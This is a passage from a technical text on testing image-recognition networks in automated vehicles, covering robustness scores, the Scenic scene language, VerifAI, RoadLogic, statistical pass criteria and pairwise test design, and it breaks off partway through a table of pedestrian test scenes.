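The network needs testing only in the region of uncertainty, which lies entirely beyond 30 metres. In the cube, a *z* of 0.2 represents 40 metres and a *z* of 0.28 represents 56 metres, so the full range is 200 metres. Distances from 30 to 60 metres make up 15% of that range, so about 850 of the 1,000 sample pictures showed the car at distances where the classifier could not affect these simulations. Inception-v3's isolated error occurred on one of these pictures, which showed the car at 4.88 metres, where the system uses radar.

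The comparison assumes that no classifier can do more damage than one that is always wrong. This is plausible for missed cars, but a network that detected the car in every other image might disrupt some braking systems more than one that never detected it. False alarms need a separate requirement. The simulation always has a car ahead, so the always-wrong classifier never causes unnecessary braking, which could lead to a rear-end collision on a busy road.

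Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, express the difference between errors and accidents in probabilities. They call a perception network faulty if it breaks its own specification, and speak of a failure if the whole system acts unsafely. If a faulty network is the only possible cause of failure, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{fault}) \times P(\text{fault})$$

Suppose a network misses the car ahead in 2% of encounters, and 5% of those misses end in a crash. Then 0.1% of encounters end in a crash. Testing the network alone can estimate how often it misses the car, but not how often a miss leads to a crash.

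Rueß and Burton also suggest deriving the network's requirement from the vehicle's. If the controller can still stop in time when the network overestimates the distance by up to five metres, then the network only has to keep its overestimates within five metres. They present this as an initial idea that still needs trials on demanding real systems.

### The robustness score

A verdict of "collision" or "no collision" does not reveal how close a run came to the other outcome. Dreossi and colleagues therefore used a *robustness score*, written ρ, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. For a simple condition such as "the distance *d* is greater than *c*", the score at time *t* is the margin. The other rules build scores for longer requirements:

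$$\rho(d > c,\, t) = d(t) - c \qquad \rho(\text{not } \varphi,\, t) = -\rho(\varphi,\, t)$$

$$\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi,\, t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi,\, t),\, \rho(\psi,\, t)\big) \qquad \rho(\text{always } \varphi) = \min_t\, \rho(\varphi,\, t)$$

In the dusk crossing described earlier, the car had to stay at least one metre from the pedestrian's line. The score is the car's distance from that line minus the required metre, so stopping four metres short scores 3 and stopping half a metre short scores −0.5. A program can search for failures by changing the scene to lower the score until it drops below zero, which is called *falsification*. The score is an incomplete measure of danger because it leaves out the speed of the impact. When a requirement combines quantities such as distance and speed, the score is the smallest of their margins, so it also depends on the choice of units.

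The braking system must always keep the distance to the obstacle above zero, so by this definition its score is the smallest distance during the run. A score of 9.93 means that the car never came closer than 9.93 metres. A score of −24.60 means that the car hit the obstacle and the simulation let the distance become negative, as if the car had driven on through it.

The map of the cube told Dreossi and colleagues which pictures to try. For AlexNet it predicted misses when the car was near the middle of the road and the brightness was 0.2. They combined such pictures with starting conditions from the region of uncertainty:

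| Starting speed | Starting distance | AlexNet | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | misses the car | −24.60 | collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | misses the car | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | misses the car | −24.38 | collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | misses the car | 9.93 | no collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | misses the car | 7.40 | no collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | misses the car | 7.67 | no collision |
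| 27 mph | 45 m | finds the car, moved to the right | 9.09 | no collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | finds the car, moved to the left | 12.41 | no collision |

Moving the obstacle sideways in the picture turned two of the collisions into safe stops, which links those collisions to the classifier's error. A test on images alone would count the harmless errors in the middle of the table against the network, although the vehicle stopped with at least seven metres to spare.

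The scores also change abruptly. At 25 mph the score is 7.67 from 45 metres but −24.60 from 40 metres. A tester who had tried only 45 metres could not have told from the score that the test from 40 metres would end in a collision. Neurohr and colleagues point out that scenario-based testing often assumes *smoothness*, meaning that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the result, and they warn that this assumption is doubtful for image classifiers.

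The danger came partly from the simulated vehicle. With the reaction time and braking force assumed for the dusk crossing, a vehicle travelling at 25 mph stops within about 16 metres, and the radar covers 30 metres. A better controller could perhaps have avoided the collisions even though AlexNet missed the car. Each test also paired the starting conditions with a single picture. A real camera would take about 27 images in the 0.9 seconds needed to drive from 40 metres to 30 metres at 25 mph, and the network might find the car in some of them.

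A later version of the paper added a test in which the network received images continuously from a driving simulator. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network on 800 road images to recognise cows, and it was right on 95% of the 200 images they had held back. This time the cube's dimensions were the cow's sideways position (up to four metres either way), its rotation, and the strength of the red in the image. They found a cluster of errors in one corner of the cube and an isolated error elsewhere. In most of the simulated drives that used the settings behind these errors, the car hit the cow.

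### One parameter setting, many images

The desert-road cube contains exactly one picture for each setting. A real road offers a vast number. A car in the middle of the road, 40 metres ahead and in poor light, may be a red hatchback or a white van, on dry asphalt or in a puddle. Let *s* be the parameters in the tester's description and *u* everything else that affects the image, down to the sensor noise. The image is then *R*(*s*, *u*), and a test on one picture checks only

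$$f(R(s,\, u_0))$$

for the one value *u*₀ that the tester or the software happened to use. The network's output for the same *s* and another *u* may be different.

If a network fails on a tenth of the images that fit a setting, a test with one randomly chosen image will pass nine times out of ten. A tester who varies *u* at random from one setting to the next can estimate the overall failure rate, but not the rate for each setting. If *u* stays the same, as the desert background did, testing even a thousand settings provides no evidence about other backgrounds. Languages such as Scenic let testers choose some of these details at random.

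A parameter may also represent less than its name suggests. Dreossi and colleagues changed the brightness of the picture. A real street gets darker at dusk, but drivers also switch on their headlights and the camera's sensor noise becomes more visible. A network could therefore pass tests on darkened daytime pictures and fail at dusk.

Adding more scene parameters would capture more of the variation between images, but not all of it. Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter around a car in city traffic. Scene parameters can therefore only partly describe the images a network will receive. They describe the scene well enough to generate relevant examples, but passing on those examples does not show that the network would pass on every image of the scene.

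### Rare but severe scenes

"Expected in deployment" can mean likely or reasonably foreseeable. A deer on a motorway at night is unlikely on any one trip, but anyone who plans for motorways should foresee it. The difference affects what a test set contains. Suppose a dangerous scene occurs on one trip in a million. A test set with one scene from each of 10,000 random trips has at most a 1% chance of including it, but a fleet that makes ten million trips a day will encounter it about ten times daily.

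Some testers use measured frequencies to decide which parameter values to keep. Neurohr and colleagues note that this assumes a scene's probability reflects its importance for safety, and warn that it can discard rare combinations with critical outcomes. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash that involved a combination of a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

Testers can meet this objection by choosing scenes for their possible consequences as well as their frequency. They can include the deer deliberately, and use its real frequency only when they estimate the overall accident rate. If they do not know which scenes are dangerous, they can search for them with a *criticality metric*, a numerical measure of how dangerous a simulated run was. A simple example is the time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

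According to Neurohr and colleagues, this search can reveal a danger only if the danger depends on a parameter in the description and the simulator computes it correctly. They recommend using several metrics because one is unlikely to capture every kind of danger. Dangerous scenes may also form separate regions of the parameter space, and a search that finds one region can miss another, so it may need to start from several points. Reading "expected" as "reasonably foreseeable" answers the objection in principle, but leaves testers with a harder search than random sampling.

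### Attackers and faulty cameras

An attacker does not choose images by how often they occur, so testers cannot reliably predict what the network will receive from how common or realistic an image is. Their options depend on how the attacker gets in. Someone who breaks into the connection between the camera and the network can send any array of pixel values, including static. Tests on realistic scenes do not protect against this, and the practical defence is to secure the connection.

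An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes the scene itself, and testers can add the sticker's position and size to their parameters. But if the sticker fills 100 × 100 pixels in the camera's view, its pattern has 30,000 colour values and so about $10^{72{,}247}$ possible versions. Printing and lighting rule out many of them, but far too many remain to list. Testers have to search for patterns that make the network misread the sign, because a random sample will seldom include the one an attacker chooses.

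Such a search can also exaggerate the risk. Rueß and Burton question whether tests with deliberately misleading images are relevant to safety when nobody knows how the errors affect the whole system. As with the missed cars above, a misread sign causes an accident only if the vehicle then acts dangerously. Still, deliberate attacks are the weakest point of the argument for testing only realistic scenes, because an attacker can look for the images that the testers left out.

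Faulty cameras are easier to include. Rueß and Burton cite lens flare, which distorts an image even when nothing in the street is unusual, and Houben and colleagues mention changes in the camera setup. Testers can describe the camera's condition with another group of parameters, *q*, for dirt, blur, dead pixels or overexposure. If *D* is the function that applies these defects to a clean image, the network receives *D*(*R*(*s*, *u*), *q*).

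The requirement may have to change as well. If mud on the lens completely hides a pedestrian, no network can find the pedestrian in that image. The network should instead output a warning that the view is blocked, and the test should check whether the vehicle slows down or relies on other sensors. Testers also can only include defects they have thought of.

### Scenes nobody listed

Houben and colleagues give a carnival and a cycling race as examples of events that may differ greatly from anything in a network's training data. Someone listing street scenes could easily forget both.

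Experts can write such lists systematically, but Neurohr and colleagues stress that no method guarantees completeness. Recordings of real traffic can fill some of the gaps if they capture the relevant details. For example, data on vehicles' positions and speeds will not show that a costume confused the camera. Neurohr and colleagues also note that dividing scenes into classes does not by itself reduce the testing effort. Testers can reduce it by leaving out whole classes, but they have to justify each omission.

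Rueß and Burton divide a system's operating conditions by whether they are safe and whether they are known. Testing aims to find the unsafe conditions that nobody knows about. Collecting more recordings helps but is expensive, and Rueß and Burton see no clear way to tell when the collection is large enough.

Another reply is to accept that the list of expected scenes is incomplete and equip the vehicle to detect when it meets a scene that is not on the list. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers state the assumptions under which the system meets its requirement, and choose assumptions the system can check while running. Rueß and Burton describe a monitor that switches from a capable but unproven controller to a simpler one with stronger safety evidence.

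Byun and Rayadurgam built a monitor of this kind for a prototype aircraft that steers itself on the ground. It compresses each camera image into *k* numbers, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, which for typical training images lie near zero, and computes a confidence score:

$$\mathrm{conf}(z) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} e^{-z_i^2/2}\right)^{1/k}$$

The score is 1 if every number is 0, 0.61 if every number is 1, and 0.14 if every number is 2. In the paper's examples, which include an ordinary view, the end of the runway, skid marks and the runway's edge, the score roughly matched how common each view was in the training data.

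A monitor of this kind detects unfamiliar images, which are not always the dangerous ones. It might flag harmless skid marks because they are rare, and miss a white truck that blends into a bright sky because the image resembles ordinary sky. Rueß and Burton add that a monitor based on the distance to the training images reports no uncertainty on those images themselves, even where the network learned the wrong answer. Switching to a simpler controller helps only if that controller can stop the vehicle safely without relying on the image that caused the problem.

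### A deployment that changes

A list that was adequate at release can become outdated. Neurohr and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules, and human drivers who change their behaviour because automated cars are on the road. Because the network's weights are frozen, it still produces the same outputs for the old test images, so the test results don't change even as the tests cover less and less of what the camera receives. For example, an operational design domain defined as "city streets with a limit of 50 km/h" keeps the same definition when those streets fill with electric scooters.

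Neurohr and colleagues therefore consider constant monitoring and a built-in update process unavoidable. Operators have to record what their vehicles encounter, add new scenes to the tests, and decide whether the vehicles may keep operating in the meantime. Retraining the network on scooters changes the weights that process every image, so the results for the old scenes no longer count as evidence, and engineers have to rerun the old tests along with the new ones. Rueß and Burton list efficient retesting of networks that keep changing as an unsolved problem.

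## Writing tests as symbolic descriptions and measuring performance against requirements

An engineer may require a car to detect pedestrians in the rain, but the network receives about 6.2 million numbers for each image, none of which stands for a pedestrian or for rain. Paardekooper and Borth (2024), in *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems*, call this a *semantic gap*. Engineers usually write requirements and operational design domains in symbols, while a trained network works on pixel statistics. *Scenario-based safety assessment of AI-enhanced automated driving systems*, a flyer from the Dutch research organisation TNO, illustrates the gap with a few pedestrian icons, each of which corresponds to different camera pixels depending on the weather and light.

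Paardekooper and Borth propose closing the gap with a probabilistic model of the operational design domain, an analysis of how AI components fail and what effects follow, and a model of whether the system's information is good enough for its purpose. Their proposal is an outline, so a tester still needs a way to produce the specific images each test needs.

A *symbolic test description* lists the objects, relations and conditions in a scene instead of its pixels. A renderer can routinely draw a pedestrian at a given position, which is much easier than the network's task of finding one in an image. Because the description specifies where the pedestrian is, it also supplies the correct answer for the test.

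Suppose a description places a car 30 metres ahead of the camera and 3 metres to the right. In the simplest camera model, a point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *fX*/*Z* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, the middle of the car appears 100 pixels to the right of the centre, and a car 1.8 metres wide appears 60 pixels wide. Software can therefore calculate the car's *bounding box*, the smallest rectangle around it, without anyone inspecting the image.

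Testers commonly compare this box with the network's by *intersection over union*, the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. If the network's box has the right size but lies 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 40 of the 80 columns they cover, so the value is 0.5. The usual rule requires a value above 0.5, so the test records both a missed car and a false alarm.

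The calculated answer can include objects that no network could find in the image. If a lorry completely hides the car, for example, the car is still in the description, so the tester also has to check what the camera can see.

### A short Scenic program

Placing objects at random seldom gives a useful scene. If a program scattered 12 cars over a map, many would face sideways and some would overlap. To avoid this, *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduces a programming language for describing scenes. The language is *probabilistic*, so a program can contain random choices. Each run produces one scene, and the program defines a distribution over scenes. Such a program resembles a logical scenario with probabilities attached to its ranges.

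The following program, adapted from one of theirs into Scenic's later notation, describes a badly parked car:

```
ego = Car
place = OrientedPoint on visible curb
tilt = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
Car left of place by 0.5, facing tilt relative to roadDirection
```

Scenic reserves the name `ego` for the object that carries the camera. The program gives no position for this car, so Scenic uses the defaults for cars, which place it at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there. These defaults come from a library that someone has to write for each simulator.

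The variable `place` is an `OrientedPoint` chosen at random on the part of the kerb visible from the camera car. An `OrientedPoint` has a direction as well as a position. Here the direction is along the road, so "left of" has a definite meaning.

For `tilt`, Scenic picks 1 or −1 with equal probability and multiplies it by a random angle between 10 and 20 degrees. The parked car therefore points either towards the kerb or away from it.

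The last line creates the parked car half a metre to the left of `place`. Scenic measures this distance from the car's side, so it needs the car's width to calculate the position of its centre. The width depends on the model, which the program does not specify. Scenic works out these dependencies and chooses the model first. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the centre is 1.4 metres from the kerb.

### Constraints and how Scenic samples from them

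Scenic prevents objects from overlapping by default, so this program needs no rule to keep the two cars apart. Scenic also requires every object to lie inside the permitted area and to be visible from the camera car. In the 2019 version, visibility depends only on distance and viewing angle, so a car hidden behind a lorry counts as visible.

Default conditions can change a test without the tester noticing. Suppose the permitted area is the road, which ends at a straight kerb, and a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is placed as the program describes. At tilts above about 13.5 degrees, one corner of the car crosses the kerb. Scenic discards such scenes, so the test set contains no car of this size at 15 or 20 degrees, although the program allows tilts up to 20.

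Testers can add *hard constraints*, which every scene must satisfy. This program asks for an oncoming car:

```
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40)), with viewAngle 30 deg
require other can see ego
```

The second car is 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera car and up to 10 metres to either side. By default it faces the direction of traffic at that point. The `require` line keeps only scenes in which the camera car is within the second car's 30-degree field of view, so the second car must point within 15 degrees of the camera car.

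A *soft constraint*, such as `require[0.5] other can see ego`, is meant to hold in at least half of the scenes. According to Fremont and colleagues, Scenic enforces it with probability 0.5 and otherwise ignores it. Whether half of the scenes then satisfy it depends on when Scenic decides whether to enforce the constraint. Suppose one in ten unconstrained scenes satisfies the condition. If Scenic decides once per scene and then draws until it gets a valid one, 55% of the finished scenes satisfy the condition. If it decides again at every attempt, as the paper's formal definition implies, the share is 0.1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 18%, because most of the attempts on which it enforces the condition fail. Testers who need a certain proportion should measure it in the finished test set.

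Scenic finds valid scenes by *rejection sampling*. It makes all the random choices, checks the conditions, and starts again if any fails. If a fraction *q* of the attempts succeeds, a scene takes 1/*q* attempts on average. The method gives exactly the distribution the program defines, but it never finishes if the conditions cannot be satisfied. Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable programs they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. Failed attempts take little computation because Scenic checks the geometry before the simulator draws anything.

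Scenic also reduces the number of attempts by *pruning*, which removes positions that cannot lead to a valid scene:

- The centre of a car 1.8 metres wide cannot be within 0.9 metres of the road's edge. On a road 7 metres wide, this excludes about a quarter of the surface.
- If two cars must face each other within 40 metres, neither can be on a stretch of road that has no opposing traffic within that distance.
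- If a scene needs three lanes side by side, Scenic can exclude narrow roads, except near another road where some of the cars could stand.

Pruning reduced the number of attempts by a factor of three or more in some experiments. It relies on the language not allowing a program to choose between branches based on a random value.

### The 2019 car-detector experiment

Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to test SqueezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars, on images rendered by the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They wrote programs for scenes with one, two, three and four cars, all facing within 10 degrees of the road's direction, and trained the network on 1,000 images from each. They then tested it on 200 new images from the same programs, and on images from two narrower versions that fixed the time and weather.

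They measured *precision*, the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and *recall*, the share of real cars that the network finds:

| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

At midnight in the rain, the network found about as many cars as in the general scenes but drew many more false boxes. The averages correspond to about 16 false boxes per 100 cars at noon and 35 at midnight. A limit on missed cars would give nearly the same result in both conditions, but the network could meet a limit on false boxes at noon and exceed it at midnight. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since their default weather settings made rain less likely than sunshine.

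A symbolic description also lets testers change one feature of a failed test and keep the rest. Fremont and colleagues chose an image of a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, in which the network had reported three cars. One box out of three was right, so the precision was 33.3%. They wrote nine programs that varied different parts of the scene, and generated 150 images from each:

| What varied | Precision |
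|---|---|
| Model and colour of the car | 80.3% |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Small changes in position and orientation | 62.8% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Model, with the car close to the camera | 58.6% |
| Position, with the car close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, with the car close and at the same angle | 52.4% |
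| Background | 50.5% |

Recall was at least 98.6% throughout, so the network's problem was drawing extra boxes. Changing the background alone left precision low, which suggests that the background was not the main cause. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision most. Allowing other viewing angles raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5%, and keeping the car close lowered it from 58.9% to 52.4%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, angle and closeness all contributed. The smaller differences are weak evidence, because the paper gives no margins of error for them.

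They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images with new ones and retrained the network. New images of close cars in general raised precision on 400 test images from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. Restricting the new images to close cars at a shallow angle raised precision only to 84.0%. Cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7%, presumably because the network adapted too closely to that one image. The description was useful because it could express a class of similar scenes.

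In another experiment, they took 5,000 images that other researchers had collected while the game's own software drove, and replaced 5% with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another. Across eight training runs, average precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and precision on the original kind of image stayed at about 73%. Results varied considerably between runs, with a spread of 6.1 points before the change and 3.2 after.

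All these gains were measured on rendered images. The game did not provide a map, so Fremont and colleagues reconstructed one from a bird's-eye picture of the game world. As a result, some cars appeared on pavements or central reservations even though the programs specified the road, and people had to remove those images by hand.

### VerifAI and later versions of Scenic

Scenic generates scenes but does not identify which ones are worth running. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that searches for them. The tester supplies a simulator, the system under test, either a set of scene parameters or a Scenic program, and a requirement on the whole system. VerifAI selects parameter values and runs the simulation, and a monitor gives the run a robustness score, as in the emergency-braking study.

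*Passive* samplers ignore this score and either draw values at random or spread them evenly. *Active* samplers use the scores of earlier runs to choose the next values. For example, cross-entropy sampling repeatedly shifts its distribution towards values that came close to a violation. VerifAI collects the failures in an *error table*, with one row for each failure and one column for each scene parameter. The table helps testers find features the failures share.

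In one example, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was to begin changing lanes at 15 metres. VerifAI could vary the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found a failure that a tester would have missed by fixing the broken-down car's colour at white. When that car was orange, the network missed the cones in front of it, so the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed into it.

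Dreossi and colleagues also reconstructed a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit an automated car because two lanes of stopped traffic had blocked their view of each other. The researchers used a Scenic program to vary the cars' starting positions around those in the accident. They ran simulations to test how early a warning from the intersection would have to arrive for the automated car to brake in time.

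The 2019 version of Scenic described only the arrangement of objects at one moment. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) extended it in *Scenic* to describe behaviour over time, so a program can make a badly parked car pull out as the camera car approaches. Programs can also combine several scenarios into a larger one and leave chosen parameters for VerifAI to search. By then, researchers had applied Scenic to an aircraft navigation system from Boeing in a flight simulator, and to the driving software Apollo in simulation and on a test track.

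### Describing the result and leaving the steps to a solver

A Scenic program largely specifies how to construct a scene. Another approach is to specify what must be true and let software find a way to achieve it. The car industry's standards body ASAM publishes two languages, both called OpenSCENARIO, that differ in this respect. OpenSCENARIO XML lists manoeuvres and their triggers step by step. OpenSCENARIO DSL is *declarative*: it states conditions on the outcome. (Tools such as RBT4DNN start from requirements in ordinary language instead.)

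*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) uses overtaking as its example. Vehicle 1 starts 10 to 20 metres behind vehicle 2 in the same lane. It must then be in a lane to the left of vehicle 2, later 1 to 10 metres ahead of it, and finally in the same lane 5 to 10 metres ahead. The description does not specify when vehicle 1 accelerates or how sharply it steers.

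RoadLogic, their open-source tool, fills in these details in several steps:

1. It translates the description into a chain of stages, with conditions for moving from each stage to the next.
2. It divides the road into cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time into equal steps. A solver searches for a sequence of moves that satisfies the conditions without collisions or impossible lane changes.
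3. A motion planner turns the moves into smooth paths that real vehicles could follow.
4. A monitor checks the finished simulation against the original description, and RoadLogic rejects it if it does not match.

The last check is necessary because a plan that works on the grid can fail once the simulated vehicles have realistic acceleration and steering.

Bartocci and colleagues tried RoadLogic on seven descriptions, including following another car, changing lanes and several kinds of overtaking. It generated ten simulations for each, usually within minutes, and all of them matched their descriptions. However, the simulations of any one description were very similar, because the solver tended to change only the end of the previous plan to make a new one. When RoadLogic chose values such as the starting distance at random before searching for a plan, 50 simulations for each description varied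 much more. But some of them did not match their description, and some searches ran out of time, especially for an overtaking scenario in which the slower vehicle had to stay in its lane.

One simulation satisfied the overtaking description but did not show overtaking in the intended sense. Vehicle 1 moved into the left lane and ended up ahead, but never moved back. Instead, vehicle 2 moved into the left lane behind it, so both vehicles were in the same lane again, as the description required. Bartocci and colleagues corrected the description by fixing vehicle 2's lane at the start and end. Under their rules for the language, these conditions apply only at those two moments, so vehicle 2 could still leave its lane and return in between.

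With any declarative test, there is a risk that the solver may satisfy the description in a way the writer did not foresee, although this can also reveal a situation that nobody had thought of testing. RoadLogic currently plans and simulates vehicle movements without producing camera images. To test a camera-based network, a tester would have to pass RoadLogic's scenarios to a simulator with a renderer, such as CARLA, which Bartocci and colleagues plan to support.

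### From a score to a verdict

In the Scenic experiment, Fremont and colleagues reported scores but no pass or fail results, because they had no threshold to compare the scores with. A pass or fail decision also has to account for chance. A network that misses a pedestrian in 10% of scenes has about a one in eight chance of missing none in 20 scenes, so a network with no misses in 20 scenes could still have a 10% miss rate.

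Suppose the requirement is that the network misses the pedestrian in at most 1% of scenes. If the true miss rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of *n* tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants this probability to be at most 5% for any network whose miss rate is 1% or more:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

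So 299 tests without a miss support the requirement at 95% confidence, which means the procedure would pass an inadequate network at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the network is good enough.

This procedure also fails many good networks. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a miss. A tester can make the procedure less strict by allowing one miss in 473 tests or two in 628, but has to choose the plan before seeing the results. Someone who repeats the 299 tests with new scenes until the network passes will eventually approve an inadequate one.

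When there are *k* misses in *n* tests, the upper confidence limit is the value of *p* that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Three misses in 1,000 tests give an observed miss rate of 0.3%, with an upper limit of about 0.77%. The network therefore meets the 1% requirement but would not meet a 0.5% requirement.

These calculations assume that tests are independent. Consecutive video frames are not, because a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same pedestrian in the next. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames cover about ten seconds and might show a single crossing. Separate runs of a Scenic program are independent if each one makes its own random choices. Failures from an active sampler are not suitable for estimating a failure rate, because the sampler is designed to search for failures. If VerifAI finds 50 failures in 100 such runs,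 the network does not necessarily fail in half of all scenes.

### Combining scene classes by frequency

A miss rate also depends on the mix of scenes. If a tester divides the scenes into classes, and class *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of what the camera encounters and has a failure rate *pᵢ*, the overall failure rate is

$$P = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Scene class | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Contribution |
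|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Pedestrian at dusk or under street lamps | 9.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road in rain | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| All encounters | 100% | | 0.16% |

The overall failure rate is well below 1%, yet the network misses one in five pedestrians on unlit roads in the rain. Engineers trying to lower the overall rate have little reason to correct this. Eliminating every failure on unlit roads in the rain would lower it by 0.02 percentage points, while reducing the daylight failure rate from 0.1% to 0.07% would lower it by 0.027.

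An overall rate helps estimate how many failures a fleet will have. To protect people in rare situations, the tester needs a separate limit and a separate sample for each class, because a random sample would contain few examples of the rarest. With Scenic, a tester can write a program for that class and generate as many examples as needed. If each of the three classes passes 299 tests without a miss, each meets the 1% limit at 95% confidence, but the chance of wrongly passing at least one class can reach about 14%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 408 tests in each class.

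Each class's share of encounters has to come from outside the test. TNO proposes a probabilistic model of the operational design domain, built from scenarios of real driving. Errors in such a model change the overall failure rate. If the rarest class made up 1% of encounters instead of 0.1%, with correspondingly less daylight, the rate would rise from 0.16% to 0.34% for the same network. Similarly, a Scenic program that draws the time of day uniformly from 24 hours gives a failure rate that may differ from the rate for the hours when people drive.

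The calculation also assumes that the renderer reproduces real scenes accurately. If it makes dark coats slightly too bright, the measured failure rate for the rarest class might be 5% when the real rate is 20%. More tests would narrow the confidence limits around 5%, making the wrong figure look more certain.

### Where the thresholds come from

The 1% in these examples is arbitrary. A tester can derive a limit from the vehicle's requirement, as in Rueß and Burton's example of a controller that tolerates distance errors of up to five metres. A tester can also compare the network with people. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) suggests that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

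This requires a measure of how much an image has changed to the human eye. Hu and colleagues use *visual information fidelity*, or VIF, which compares an altered image with the original and equals 1 when the quality is just as good. Their measure of visual change is

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \mathrm{VIF}$$

and they set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. A small amount of frost on the image gives a value near 0, and frost that hides almost everything gives a value near 1. The measure suits changes such as blur, noise and lower contrast.

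To find out how much change people tolerate in an image, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 participants online. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and had to decide whether the picture had contained a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and different brightness, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each. Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The limit for each kind of change is the point where people's performance drops significantly.

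Each limit belongs to one of two requirements. *Correctness-preservation* requires the network to be right at least as often on the altered images as on the originals. For frost on ordinary photographs, it applies up to a visual change of 0.84. *Prediction-preservation* requires the network's answers for altered images to match its answers for the originals, right or wrong, at least as consistently as they do when the images are barely altered. For frost, it applies up to 0.91. Testers can check prediction-preservation without labels, which helps when they have no oracle.

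The two requirements can rank networks differently. In the tests with added noise, one of six networks came closest to preserving correctness but ranked fifth for consistency. It was right about equally often with and without the noise, but not always on the same pictures.

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements at 95% confidence. Under frost, the networks for ordinary photographs lost 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. Networks for the tiny pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection lost 1.9 to 5.3 points, even though the human limit for frost on those pictures was only 0.61.

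The result is partly due to the strictness of the check. In the noise test, the classifier ResNet50 was right on 99.53% of the original images, and its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points on the altered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass, the estimated loss plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. With that much spread, ResNet50 would have needed an accuracy of about 100.5% on the noisy images. Larger batches of images would reduce the spread, and a requirement that allowed a small loss, such as half a point, would be easier to test.

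The human limits also apply only to recognising cars in one collection of photographs, and Hu and colleagues warn against transferring them to other kinds of image. A driver usually has longer than 200 milliseconds and sees the scene move, so may cope with more frost than the participants did. Hu and colleagues also gave all settings of each change equal weight, although heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

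A limit of this kind determines how bad an image may become before the tester stops expecting a correct answer, but not how many errors are acceptable. In a worked example, Hu and colleagues describe a network that recognises the car in one of three original pictures and in two of six altered ones. The network satisfies correctness-preservation because its accuracy is 33% in both cases. A tester who adopts their proposal therefore still needs an absolute limit on missed cars, derived from what the vehicle does when the network misses one.

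## How many scenes must be tested, and when to stop

Once the requirement and threshold are set, the tester must choose the scenes and decide how many are enough. There are far fewer scene descriptions than images, but their number also grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which a simulator could render in 12 days at one scene a second. Ul Haq and colleagues use 32 parameters for their driving simulator. At four values each, that would give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, as many as there are black-and-white images of 8 × 8 pixels. Rendering them all would take about 585 million years, even at a thousand scenes a second.

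### Covering every pair of values

*Combinatorial testing* relaxes the goal. The tests no longer have to include every combination of all the parameters, only every combination of values for any *t* of them. With *t* = 2, this is pairwise testing. Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a program with four parameters of three values each, for which nine tests cover every pair, compared with 81 for every combination. For a pedestrian scene, the nine tests could be:

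| Test | Time | Weather | Distance | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | 10 m | pale |
| 2 | day | rain | 30 m | medium |
| 3 | day | fog | 50 m | dark |
| 4 | dusk | dry | 30 m | dark |
| 5 | dusk | rain | 50 m | pale |
| 6 | dusk | fog | 10 m | medium |
| 7 | night | dry | 50 m | medium |
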